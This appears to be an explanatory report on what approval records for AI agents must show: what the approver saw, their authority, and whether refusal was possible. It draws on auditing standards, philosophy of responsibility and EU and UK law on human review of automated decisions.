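# Approval records for automated and agentic systems: proving what the approver saw, what authority they held and whether they could refuse

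## What an approval record is, and why a signature proves little

An approval record is the stored evidence of one decision to let a proposed action go ahead, and of the conditions under which someone made it. Countersigned cheques and initialled purchase orders are old forms, and a line in a software log is the newer one. Companies now let AI systems send emails, change databases and move money, and they often require a person to approve the riskier steps. When such a step goes wrong, the company's defence is that a person approved it. The strength of that defence depends on what the record shows about what the approver saw, what authority they had, what else they could have done, and whether a refusal would have stopped the action.

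In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI system to read invoices and prepare payments. The system proposes paying $48,000 to a supplier whose bank details have just changed. The payment goes out, and the log entry for it contains only the word "approved", a name and a time.

Changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, in which a thief writes in the supplier's name and asks the customer to use a new account. They are also an ordinary event, because suppliers do change banks. The approver was there to tell the two apart, and nobody can learn from the log line whether they tried. It leaves open:

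- whether the approver saw the new account number and the fact of the change, or only a supplier's name and an amount;
- whether the payment system received the same values that the approver saw;
- whether the named person made the click, or somebody else did while logged in as them;
- whether that person had authority over $48,000, and over a first payment to a new account;
- whether they could have held the payment, telephoned the supplier or passed the matter to someone senior;
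- whether the money would have stayed put if they had refused, or had already left;
- how long they looked, and how many other requests they handled that hour;
- which system wrote the line, and whether other payments went out without one.

A completed record for the same payment, which comes near the end, has to deal with each of these.

### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, payment or database functions. In a tool call, the agent sends another program the name of a function, such as "make payment", and the action arguments, which are the values that fix what the action does. Here they are the supplier, the amount and the destination account. Changing one digit of the account number makes it a different action, although "pay the supplier's invoice" describes both. The approver is the person who has to accept or refuse the proposed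 action before it runs. The line in the example is only a confirmation, which is a logged click or reply. It is not a grant, which is a permission that an access-control system issues.

An audit trail is the set of records that lets a reader follow a transaction from its beginning to its entry in the accounts. The approval record is one of them. *AS 1105*, a financial auditing standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of company auditors, defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses in reaching a conclusion, including information that contradicts management's claims. Under the standard, the relevance of evidence depends on the particular claim being tested. The log line is fair evidence that an event took place under a certain account at a certain time, but very weak evidence that somebody weighed the change of bank details.

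### Approving an action, a plan or a rule

What an approval record must hold depends on how general the approval is. If the approver accepted a single payment, the record needs the action arguments as they stood when they approved it, and proof that the payment system ran those values.

But companies often pay in batches. Suppose the $48,000 was one of sixty invoices in a payment run. The record then has to preserve the list as it stood when the approver accepted it, so that an auditor can rule out a later addition. It also has to show whether the approver was shown the individual lines or only the total.

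Approving a plan is less specific than approving a single action. Someone who accepts "reconcile the supplier accounts and pay whatever is due" does so before the amounts have been determined, so there are no action arguments to store. The record needs the text of the plan, any limits the approver set, and a link from each later payment to the step that is supposed to cover it. Whether "whatever is due" included a payment to a new bank account is a matter of interpretation, and someone reading a log that marks the payment itself as "approved" can't tell that any interpretation was involved.

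Under a standing rule, nobody reviews the individual payment. Suppose the finance director has decided that the agent may pay any invoice under $50,000 that matches a purchase order. The agent can then pay a matching $48,000 invoice without further approval. The record should document the decision to adopt the rule, including its wording and version, who adopted it and on what authority, and when it takes effect and expires. For each payment, the record also needs evidence that the software applied the rule correctly. Naming the director as the payment's approver would be misleading, because the director approved a class of payments, perhaps months earlier and without considering changed bank details.

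A standing rule can still be a sound control. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard on auditing a company's internal controls, generally treats an automated control as lower risk than one that relies on a person, if the company's general controls over its computer systems work. That presumption fits a fixed comparison of two numbers, but it fits less well when an AI model judges whether an invoice "matches".

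### How auditors came to distrust the sign-off

Long before AI agents existed, financial auditors had to deal with signatures that proved little. US federal law has required public companies to keep internal accounting controls since the 1970s. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added a yearly assessment by management and, at larger companies, an independent auditor's opinion on that assessment. Many of the controls that auditors must test are management review controls, in which a manager looks over some figures and signs. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) defines them as reviews in which knowledgeable staff check aggregated financial information or estimates for misstatements. A monthly comparison of spending against budget is a typical example.

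The regulator's inspectors frequently cited audit firms for weak testing of management reviews. In 46 of 309 audits by eight large firms (15 per cent), they found that the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on internal control. In 39 of those 46, it also lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the financial statements. These figures cover every kind of failing, including poorly chosen controls and untested computer reports, so they do not measure how often an auditor accepted a signature without checking further.

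In October 2013, staff at the audit regulator, the PCAOB, warned auditors in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. The audit profession's own policy body, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), repeated the sentence almost at once in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*, and added that an auditor cannot make up for the missing evidence by relying on what management says when asked.

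The reason is a matter of simple probability. A signature supports the claim of a careful review only so far as careful reviewers sign more often than careless ones. In odds form:

odds of a careful review, given a signature = prior odds × P(signature | careful) ÷ P(signature | careless)

In a hypothetical case, a careful reviewer signs 98 per cent of requests and refuses 2 per cent, while a reviewer who never looks signs them all. A signature then slightly lowers the odds that the reviewer was careful, multiplying them by 0.98. A missing signature is much stronger evidence, because it suggests that the review never took place. Similarly, the PCAOB recognises that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

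Keeping more records does not help either, because under the PCAOB standard on evidence, more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality. Ten thousand log lines reading "approved" have the same defect as one. In the PCAOB alert, the staff also reminded auditors that they must test a control directly and cannot infer that it works because they found no errors in the accounts. So even if the $48,000 reached the real supplier, an auditor would learn almost nothing about the approval from that.

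### Design and operation

Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness separately. For design, the PCAOB standard has the auditor determine whether the control would achieve its purpose, and could prevent or detect material errors or fraud, if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. For operation, the auditor determines whether the control runs as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

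The payment approval can fail in its design or in its operation. Suppose the approval screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but no account number. Even the most careful approver could not catch a false account from that screen, so the design is at fault. Now suppose the screen shows the old and new account numbers side by side, and the procedure requires a call to a telephone number already on file. If the approver clicks without calling, the design is adequate but the operation has failed. The log contains the same word, name and time in both cases.

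The PCAOB staff listed six things to examine when judging the design of a management review. The first is the objective, meaning the risk the review is meant to address. A manager who approves the $48,000 to confirm that the department has the budget is performing a useful check, but that check does not protect against a stolen supplier identity. An auditor who asks only whether "the approval control" operated will miss this gap.

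A review's precision depends on what the reviewer expects to see, how far the figures are aggregated and how large a difference must be before anyone investigates it. A review of individual items is generally more precise than a review of totals, which is the problem with the sixty-invoice batch. If staff look closely only at payments above $50,000, they won't look closely at one of $48,000, even if it is odd in other ways.

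The auditor also examines the steps for identifying, investigating and resolving differences. For the payment, that means checking what the approver is supposed to do after noticing that the account number does not match the supplier file. If the procedure has no step between noticing the mismatch and clicking to approve, the approver can accomplish little by paying attention.

The reviewer's competence and authority form one item on the list, although a reviewer can have one without the other. A junior clerk may know the supplier well enough to find the change suspicious but have no power to hold the payment, while a finance director may have that power and know nothing about the supplier. A name in a log doesn't establish either competence or authority, and a job title establishes at most a presumption of one of them.

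The fifth item is frequency, meaning that the review must happen often enough to prevent or detect errors before they have a material effect. A monthly review may be enough for accounting entries, since someone can correct them. A transfer to a thief's account may be unrecoverable within hours, so a weekly review of completed payments is a different control from approval beforehand, even if both look the same in the log.

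The last item, the information used in the review, is the most directly relevant to agents. When a reviewer relies on a system-generated report, the PCAOB staff expect the auditor to test the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness as well as the review itself. Inspectors had found firms that never tested the logic of the queries behind such reports. An approval screen is a report of this kind. If the agent requesting the payment also writes the summary that the approver reads, and the summary omits a change of bank details, even a diligent approver can unknowingly approve a fraudulent payment.

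PCAOB staff illustrated how to test the operation of a review with the example of a company with four branches. Each branch controller compares monthly expenses with the forecast and the previous year, investigates differences above a set threshold and discusses them with the chief financial officer. For selected months, the auditor obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis and compares the results. The auditor also inspects what the chief financial officer received, and observes some of the meetings or reads summaries of them. The PCAOB standard ranks repeating the work, called re-performance, as the strongest test, followed by inspecting documents, observing staff and asking them. The auditor can re-perform a review only if the company kept the information the reviewer saw, which a log line does not contain.

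### Whether the alert still stands

The alert never had the force of a rule, as its first page states, but it remains current as guidance. The PCAOB still lists it on its *Staff Guidance* page and does not list it under *Archived Standards and Guidance*, the page for outdated and superseded documents.

The binding requirements are in the standards. The alert cites Auditing Standard No. 5, which became AS 2201 when the regulator renumbered its standards at the end of 2016. Paragraphs .42 to .45 cover the tests of design and operation. Amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on 15 December 2026 change only paragraph .09, on planning, and add a paragraph .99. AS 1105 requires the auditor to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces. Its newer paragraph .10A covers electronic information that the company received from outside and passes to its auditor, which would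 include a supplier's emailed notice of new bank details. The auditor must understand where the information came from and test whether the company modified it, or test the controls over its handling. The paragraph applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

None of this was written with AI agents in mind, and the PCAOB has begun to address them only in outline. Its agenda as of November 2026, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists planned staff guidance on how a company's use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting affects the audit, but no project to amend AS 2201. Within the profession, CAQ (2026) warned that AI in everyday business software is changing how work is routed and reviewed, and what the evidence looks like.

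### How far the lesson carries

An auditor of internal control tests samples to give an opinion on a company's controls overall, and a control can pass with some deviations, but someone investigating the $48,000 payment wants to know about one decision. The standards also address errors large enough to matter to investors, and $48,000 is far below that at a big company. So the audit rules don't determine what an approval record for an agent's payment must contain, but their reasoning about evidence still applies, because it doesn't depend on the size of the sum.

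Detailed documentation can also become a burden. Fogarty and his co-authors conducted 32 interviews, 24 with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight with their auditors. The company staff complained that each detailed account of a judgement prompted questions that required still more documentation, with little benefit to the control. The sample is small, bodies linked to auditors and finance executives supported the research, and the researchers gathered perceptions without measuring whether the extra paperwork caught errors. The complaint is still plausible, and it is a reason not to make every approver write a long justification. It is a weaker objection to storing the screen, the action arguments and the approver's spending limit, because software can capture these without extra work from the approver.

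None of the six items covers whether the reviewer was able to refuse. The omission makes sense for reviews of amounts already recorded, where a reviewer who finds an error asks for a correction. But an approver reviews an action before it happens, and if they have no way to prevent it, their competence and the quality of their information make no difference to the outcome.

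## What it means that refusal was possible

Most approval screens have a reject button, but the button alone does not settle whether the approver could have refused. An approver could refuse a proposed action if five things were true when they made the decision:

1. they knew that refusing was an option;
2. refusing lay within their authority;
3. they had the time and the information to choose it;
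4. choosing it would have stopped the action;
5. its cost to them was not prohibitive.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. With the $48,000 payment to a supplier with changed bank details, a new employee may think the reject button is only for reporting technical faults. A clerk may know what the button does but work under a policy that lets only the treasury team hold a payment. Another approver may have the authority but get only ten seconds to decide and a screen that doesn't show the account number. The payment system may release the money at five o'clock even if someone has clicked reject. The button may also work, but the last person who used it may have lost their job.

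A refusal is effective if it stops the action. A company can make every refusal effective and still have approvers who cannot refuse, because they don't know they can or because the consequences for them would be too serious. Someone also has to decide how much time and information an approver needs, and how serious the consequences of refusing can be before the approver has no real choice. Ten seconds may be enough to consider the monthly electricity bill but far too little to consider a new bank account.

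### Evidence about a refusal that never took place

When an approver approves a payment, the event log has no entry for what would have happened if they had refused. An auditor needs to establish the counterfactual that the payment would have stopped if the approver had refused. This is a stronger claim than "If the approver refused, the payment stopped." In elementary logic, an "if–then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the weaker claim is true of every approved payment, even if nobody connected the reject button.

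In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define control over a machine using conditionals of this stronger kind, which they take from the philosopher Robert Nozick. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs without error, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a year of payments that all went out after approval is equally consistent with a system that waits for the approver and one that pays regardless.

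So the evidence has to concern the mechanism and the circumstances, and there is some to be had for each condition.

| Condition | Evidence a record can hold | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the option | The screen with its reject control; training; the person's earlier refusals | Whether they had it in mind that day |
| Authority | The grant or policy in force at that time | Whether colleagues respected it in practice |
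| Time and information | The content on display; the deadline; the number of requests waiting | Whether they took the content in |
| Refusal would have stopped the action | The order of events; the setting that made the payment wait; the fate of other refusals under the same software | Whether this refusal would have gone the same way |
| Cost not prohibitive | Rules on refusals; what happened to people who refused before | What this person feared |

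Some of this evidence is hard to recover later. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion on a European Commission web forum, one contributor, Royce Priem, observed that whether anyone could still intervene is a momentary state of the system, and argued that later documentation cannot reconstruct it if no software captures it at the time. That is slightly too strong, since an investigator who has the old software and its settings can sometimes work out what state the system was in. But if the record gives only a name and a time, it is hard to establish months later whether a particular payment was still waiting at 14:32.

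### Four hard cases

An approver may reject a payment, only for an identical request to appear a minute later, and again after each rejection until they accept. The log may keep only the acceptance. Each rejection did hold the payment back briefly, but a better test of refusal is whether it stopped the action, identified by its supplier, amount and account, rather than whether it closed one numbered request. If the approver can keep rejecting indefinitely and the money never moves, refusal is possible, though it takes more patience with every round. If the software passes the request to a colleague after the third rejection, or pays when a timer runs out, the approver can only delay the payment.

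Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call these "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace where people ignore the overseer's actions by default. But resubmission can be legitimate. If the agent returns with evidence that somebody has telephoned the supplier, the approver has a new case to consider. An auditor can tell the two situations apart only if the record links the requests and preserves what changed between them.

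An approver may be unable to stop a payment because a superior, such as the finance director, would overrule any refusal. Refusing would still make the director decide for themselves, knowing that somebody had objected, and the director might then look at the bank details. Pressing a disconnected button would not prompt that second decision. The record should say that the approver could withhold their own approval but could not stop the payment, and it should name the person who could. The claim that the director would have overruled a refusal also needs decent evidence, such as nine overrulings in ten refusals, rather than the approver's untested hunch.

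An approver who would lose their job for refusing can still block the action. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a production line for no reason. Refusal that leads to dismissal falls somewhere between the two. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) offers a usable test by imagining a penalty so harsh that any reasonable person would give in. An awkward conversation is not that harsh, but losing one's livelihood over a supplier payment probably is. The answer also depends on the stakes, because most people would expect more courage from an approver whose signature might get somebody killed.

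Small burdens can also discourage refusal. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output through. Companies rarely write threats down, and a low number of refusals is poor evidence that people felt free to refuse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about members of the public, some of whom don't contest automated decisions because they fear being worse off. An investigator therefore has to check how the company treated earlier objectors and whether it protects them.

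In the simplest case, the approver gets the request after the action has run and can no longer refuse it. If the money left at 9:00 and the approver clicked at 9:20, the click approved nothing, even if it was logged as an approval. The approver may still be able to decide whether to recall the payment, and Sterz and colleagues count the reversal of faulty decisions as a form of oversight. But a recall is a different action that must meet the five conditions itself, and it may fail if the thief has already emptied the account.

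### Frankfurt's case: control without blame, blame without control

People often try to escape blame by claiming they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) traces this excuse to the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose test for harsh penalties appears above, argued that this principle is false.

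In Frankfurt's first examples, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, Jones panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone, and Frankfurt does not hold him responsible. In another, Jones would have given in to the threat but acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt holds him fully responsible in this version because the threat was not why he acted. A critic can reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

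Frankfurt therefore changed the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers to keep his own involvement hidden. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the action, he will make him decide for it, by a threat, by hypnosis or by interfering with his brain. Jones decides on the action by himself, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt considers him just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to step in played no part in what happened. In place of the old principle, he proposes that a person is not responsible for an act if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

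A similar case could arise in payment approval if somebody configured the system to send the $48,000 even when the approver clicks "reject", without the approver knowing. The approver sees the changed bank details, can't be bothered to phone the supplier, and approves. They did not control the outcome, because the money would have been sent either way. They can still be blamed for approving carelessly, because a setting they didn't know about cannot have influenced their decision.

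Conversely, an approver who could have stopped a payment sometimes deserves little blame for letting it through. For example, an approver with a working reject button might call the supplier's number on file, reach an impostor who has diverted the line, and approve the payment in good faith. Whether the approver controlled the outcome depends largely on how the payment system worked, while blame depends on what they knew and why they acted. An auditor testing the control needs evidence about the system even when the approver did nothing wrong.

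Philosophers still argue over whether Frankfurt refuted the old principle. One reply, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the flicker of freedom, is that Black needs some early sign of what Jones is about to decide. Jones could have given a different sign, so he still had a slight alternative. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* goes further and holds that people persuaded by Frankfurt's stories have fallen for a bad argument. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accepts that the stories separate responsibility from control, but denies that they reconcile responsibility with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens.

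The approval case does not depend on which side of this debate is right. The faulty setting changes only what happens after the approver decides, whereas Black would have changed Jones's decision. The approver could have clicked "reject", and the log would have recorded that act. Even someone who holds that blame requires the ability to do otherwise can therefore blame them for clicking "approve". A true Frankfurt case would need something like a screen that shows a forged supplier confirmation, convincing enough to change anyone's mind, whenever the cursor moves towards the reject button.

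### Two neighbouring accounts

Sterz and colleagues ask the broader question of when human oversight of an AI system is effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk and conclude that the overseer needs four things. The first two are causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The overseer also needs self-control, so that they can decide on any available course and follow it through, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly. On this account, the first three together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

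Much of the five-part test fits inside this scheme. Knowing about the option and having the information to use it belong to epistemic access, and being able to stop the action is causal power. Time affects both, because an overseer with only a split second may be unable to understand the problem or stop the action. Authority is not listed separately among the scheme's four parts. A clerk who rejects a payment without permission has causal power, but the company can treat the refusal as misconduct and undo it, which is a reason for an approval record to cover authority separately.

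The consequences an approver would face for refusing are harder to classify. They come closest to self-control, an idea Sterz and colleagues borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who count coercive threats among the things that excuse a person.

The four conditions also require more than the possibility of refusal. An approver bribed by the thief could refuse but doesn't want to, so their oversight is worthless even though all five conditions hold. The self-control condition also covers tiredness and boredom. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. An approver on the three-hundredth request of the day may similarly have enough time and a well-designed screen but be too tired or bored to use them. The wording "time and information" does not cover this, which is one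 reason to examine how approvers perform as well as what the company gave them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account for the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" without settling what it meant. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Their account sets two necessary conditions. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. Under *tracing*, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and that others may justly hold them to account for its effects.

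Neither condition requires somebody who can refuse each action. A commander who understands a weapon well and sends it only where it will behave as intended may have control without approving every attack. Similarly, a finance director who writes a careful standing rule may have meaningful control over payments that nobody reviews individually. But an approver with a working reject button may be part of a system that nobody controls in this sense. In a case Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. No single approval record could reveal this failure, because it lies in what several people understood long before the decision.

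### Does the approver have to answer for the result?

After a loss, a company may argue as follows:

1. The approver could have refused the payment.
2. They approved it.
3. The loss resulted from the payment.
4. Anyone who could have refused an action, and approved it, must answer for what results from it.
5. So the approver must answer for the loss.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise requires all five conditions, but in practice the evidence for it is often only a button on a screen. The fourth premise is ambiguous because "answer for" can mean either giving an account or accepting blame. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) uses accountability in the milder sense, as a duty to explain oneself to a body that can ask questions and judge the conduct. It is reasonable to expect such an explanation from anyone who could have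 refused. The case of the approver who rang the supplier and reached an impostor shows that the premise is false if "answer for" means accepting blame.

The argument does not support the sixth line companies are tempted to add, that they and the system's designers are therefore not accountable. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer and the organisation that deploys the system can both be responsible for the same risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an AI agent that froze borrowers' accounts after a human reviewer handling three hundred proposals a day approved the freezes. It concludes that the company operating the agent is accountable for the frozen accounts, because approval does not transfer accountability. It presents this as a proposition, not settled law, and notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for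 and the person who reviews its work.

Approvers may not judge their own responsibility by how much power they had. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, and a simulated AI adviser left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. Participants could also reject all six. Those with one selectable action felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups, so participants who felt less responsible did not appear to blame the developer more.

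In the last emergency, just before participants rated their responsibility, every action led to a crash. People with several buttons reported more responsibility even though no button could have prevented that crash. The task was a simulation with untrained participants, and feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. Still, the result is a reason for caution when approvers say afterwards that the decision was theirs. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, which Faas and colleagues explain by noting that rejecting could not resolve the emergency. They also warn that designers may be tempted to add empty choices so that somebody keeps feeling responsible.

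### The objection that oversight moves the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this worry its best-known name. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, drew the idea from accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator for the relevant water level, and managers had tolerated a recurring pipe fault for weeks. The press blamed human error. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. But the car's software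 had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the vehicle's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish also mentions a 2015 proposal by Tesla that drivers approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click would record the driver's consent, but only as confirmation of a manoeuvre the car had already selected.

Green (2021) extends the charge to rules and procedures in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. After reviewing 41 policies, he argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies shift accountability from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff. He points to a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief,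 whose department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet Green reports that the chief admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have checked the match, but leaders had chosen to give them this system.

An approval record carries the approver's name, but usually not the name of whoever designed the screen, set the quota or decided that refusals should expire after an hour. The more convincingly a company can prove that a particular person clicked "approve", the easier it is to end the inquiry with that person.

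A fuller record also exposes the conditions the organisation set. If the stored screen has no account number on it, the fault lies with whoever designed the screen. If the approver had ten seconds and forty requests waiting, somebody chose that workload. Elish's own counterexample, the Therac-25, gives this some support. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but its operators did not become the scapegoats. Elish says this was partly because the machine had plainly failed to work as designed, and partly because months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known.

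How well the reply works depends on what the company chooses to record and who can read it. A record that lists every click the approver made but omits workload, screen design and what happened to earlier refusals would make the crumple zone worse. Someone outside the approver's chain of command also has to see the evidence, because the managers who set the conditions have little reason to draw attention to them. Approvers can also be partly at fault for working under bad conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who operate a system have a duty to check beforehand whether it will let them do what they should. They add that designers must not make such checks too difficult. An approver who has no safe way to test the reject button therefore has a fair excuse for never having tried it.

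Green also objects that even perfect oversight would lend legitimacy to systems an agency should not be using at all, and would make its leaders harder to hold to account for adopting them. No record of individual approvals can meet this objection. He would require a written justification before adoption, with experimental evidence that people can oversee the system, followed by public review. Public review has no obvious equivalent inside a private company, but a company could still write the justification. For the payment agent, it would record who decided to deploy it, the evidence that approvers could catch its mistakes, and whether that person was free to refuse.

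## What the law requires of a human reviewer and of the logs

Several laws require a person to review certain automated decisions, and some also require logs. Each of these laws covers some of the five conditions for a possible refusal, but none adopts the five as its test.

The laws apply only to certain decisions. The EU's AI Act applies its oversight and logging rules only to "high-risk" systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Data protection law in the EU and the UK, and privacy law in California, cover significant decisions about people. None of these laws would normally cover the $48,000 supplier payment, even if the money went to a thief.

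But suppose the same company lets its agent screen job applicants and has a recruiter approve each rejection. Any of these laws could apply, depending on where the company and the applicants are, and the recruiter's part in the rejections would have legal consequences.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. A recruiter disregards the agent's low score before the rejection goes out, but reverses a rejection afterwards, when the company may already have filled the job. Stopping the system to help one applicant halts the screening of all of them. If the agent sends rejection emails within seconds, a recruiter who has all three powers on paper might still be unable to hold one back.

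Article 26 places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and must keep logs.

Article 12 covers logging and sets a stricter list of requirements for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). For a recruitment system, it does not name a record that would prove the recruiter could have refused.

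None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to the regulation's preamble, the duties were postponed because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were late, which had made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

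The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that installs a recruitment agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore remain exempt from Articles 12, 14 and 26 indefinitely. Companies often replace the AI model inside an agent, however, and will need to know whether a new model counts as a significant change.

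The same regulation loosened a general duty on staff training, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which could specify what a log should contain about the human reviewer.

### Decisions made "solely" by machine

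The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company cannot avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve" on everything, because under the EU test human involvement must be more than token and come from someone with authority to change the decision.

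The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained the test more fully in 2019, when the GDPR still applied in the UK. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports that reviewers needed the authority to override the system and the confidence that nobody would penalise them for it. The second requirement covers the fifth condition, whether reviewers are penalised for refusing, which most later rules leave out.

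The ICO also wanted organisations to monitor reviewers who routinely agreed with the system. If those reviewers could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions might count as solely automated. A recruiter who approves every rejection may be working with an accurate system, so agreement alone proves little, but under this approach the company needs evidence that the recruiter assessed the outputs. The blog post was an early discussion on which the ICO invited comments, so it did not create a duty to keep such evidence.

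### The UK rules since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR. The changes took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The old rules prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, except in specified circumstances. The new rules provide "a right of challenge with safeguards", in the ICO's words (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). Organisations may now make most such decisions if they tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

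A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same phrase appears in the separate law-enforcement rules in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act 2018. Those rules cover only decisions with an adverse effect, while the general rules also cover favourable ones. Both sets of rules require attention to how far a decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The statutory wording does not explain what makes involvement "meaningful".

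If the recruiter's involvement in the recruitment agent's decisions is meaningful, the company does not owe rejected applicants the safeguards for automated decisions. The company therefore has a reason to claim that a person decided, and an applicant who doubts this cannot see what happened on the recruiter's screen.

### The ICO's draft guidance

The ICO interprets the phrase in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May and scheduled the final version for winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a later statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

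In the chapter that deals with human involvement, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator sets five criteria. The person involved should:

1. assess and review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence the outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
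5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If the recruiter examines one rejection in twenty, the other nineteen are solely automated.

Designing the system does not count as involvement either, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. Nor does entering the data that the system evaluates. In the ICO's example of real involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the human resources manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

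The draft treats simple standing rules differently. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept and its software applies that rule, the ICO regards the decision as the shop's own. But a system that evaluates a tenant's rental history and behaviour to judge whether they are a risk is making a decision itself. A finance director's rule to pay matching invoices under $50,000 resembles the card rule. An instruction to "reject unsuitable applicants" resembles the tenant check, because the agent has to work out who is unsuitable.

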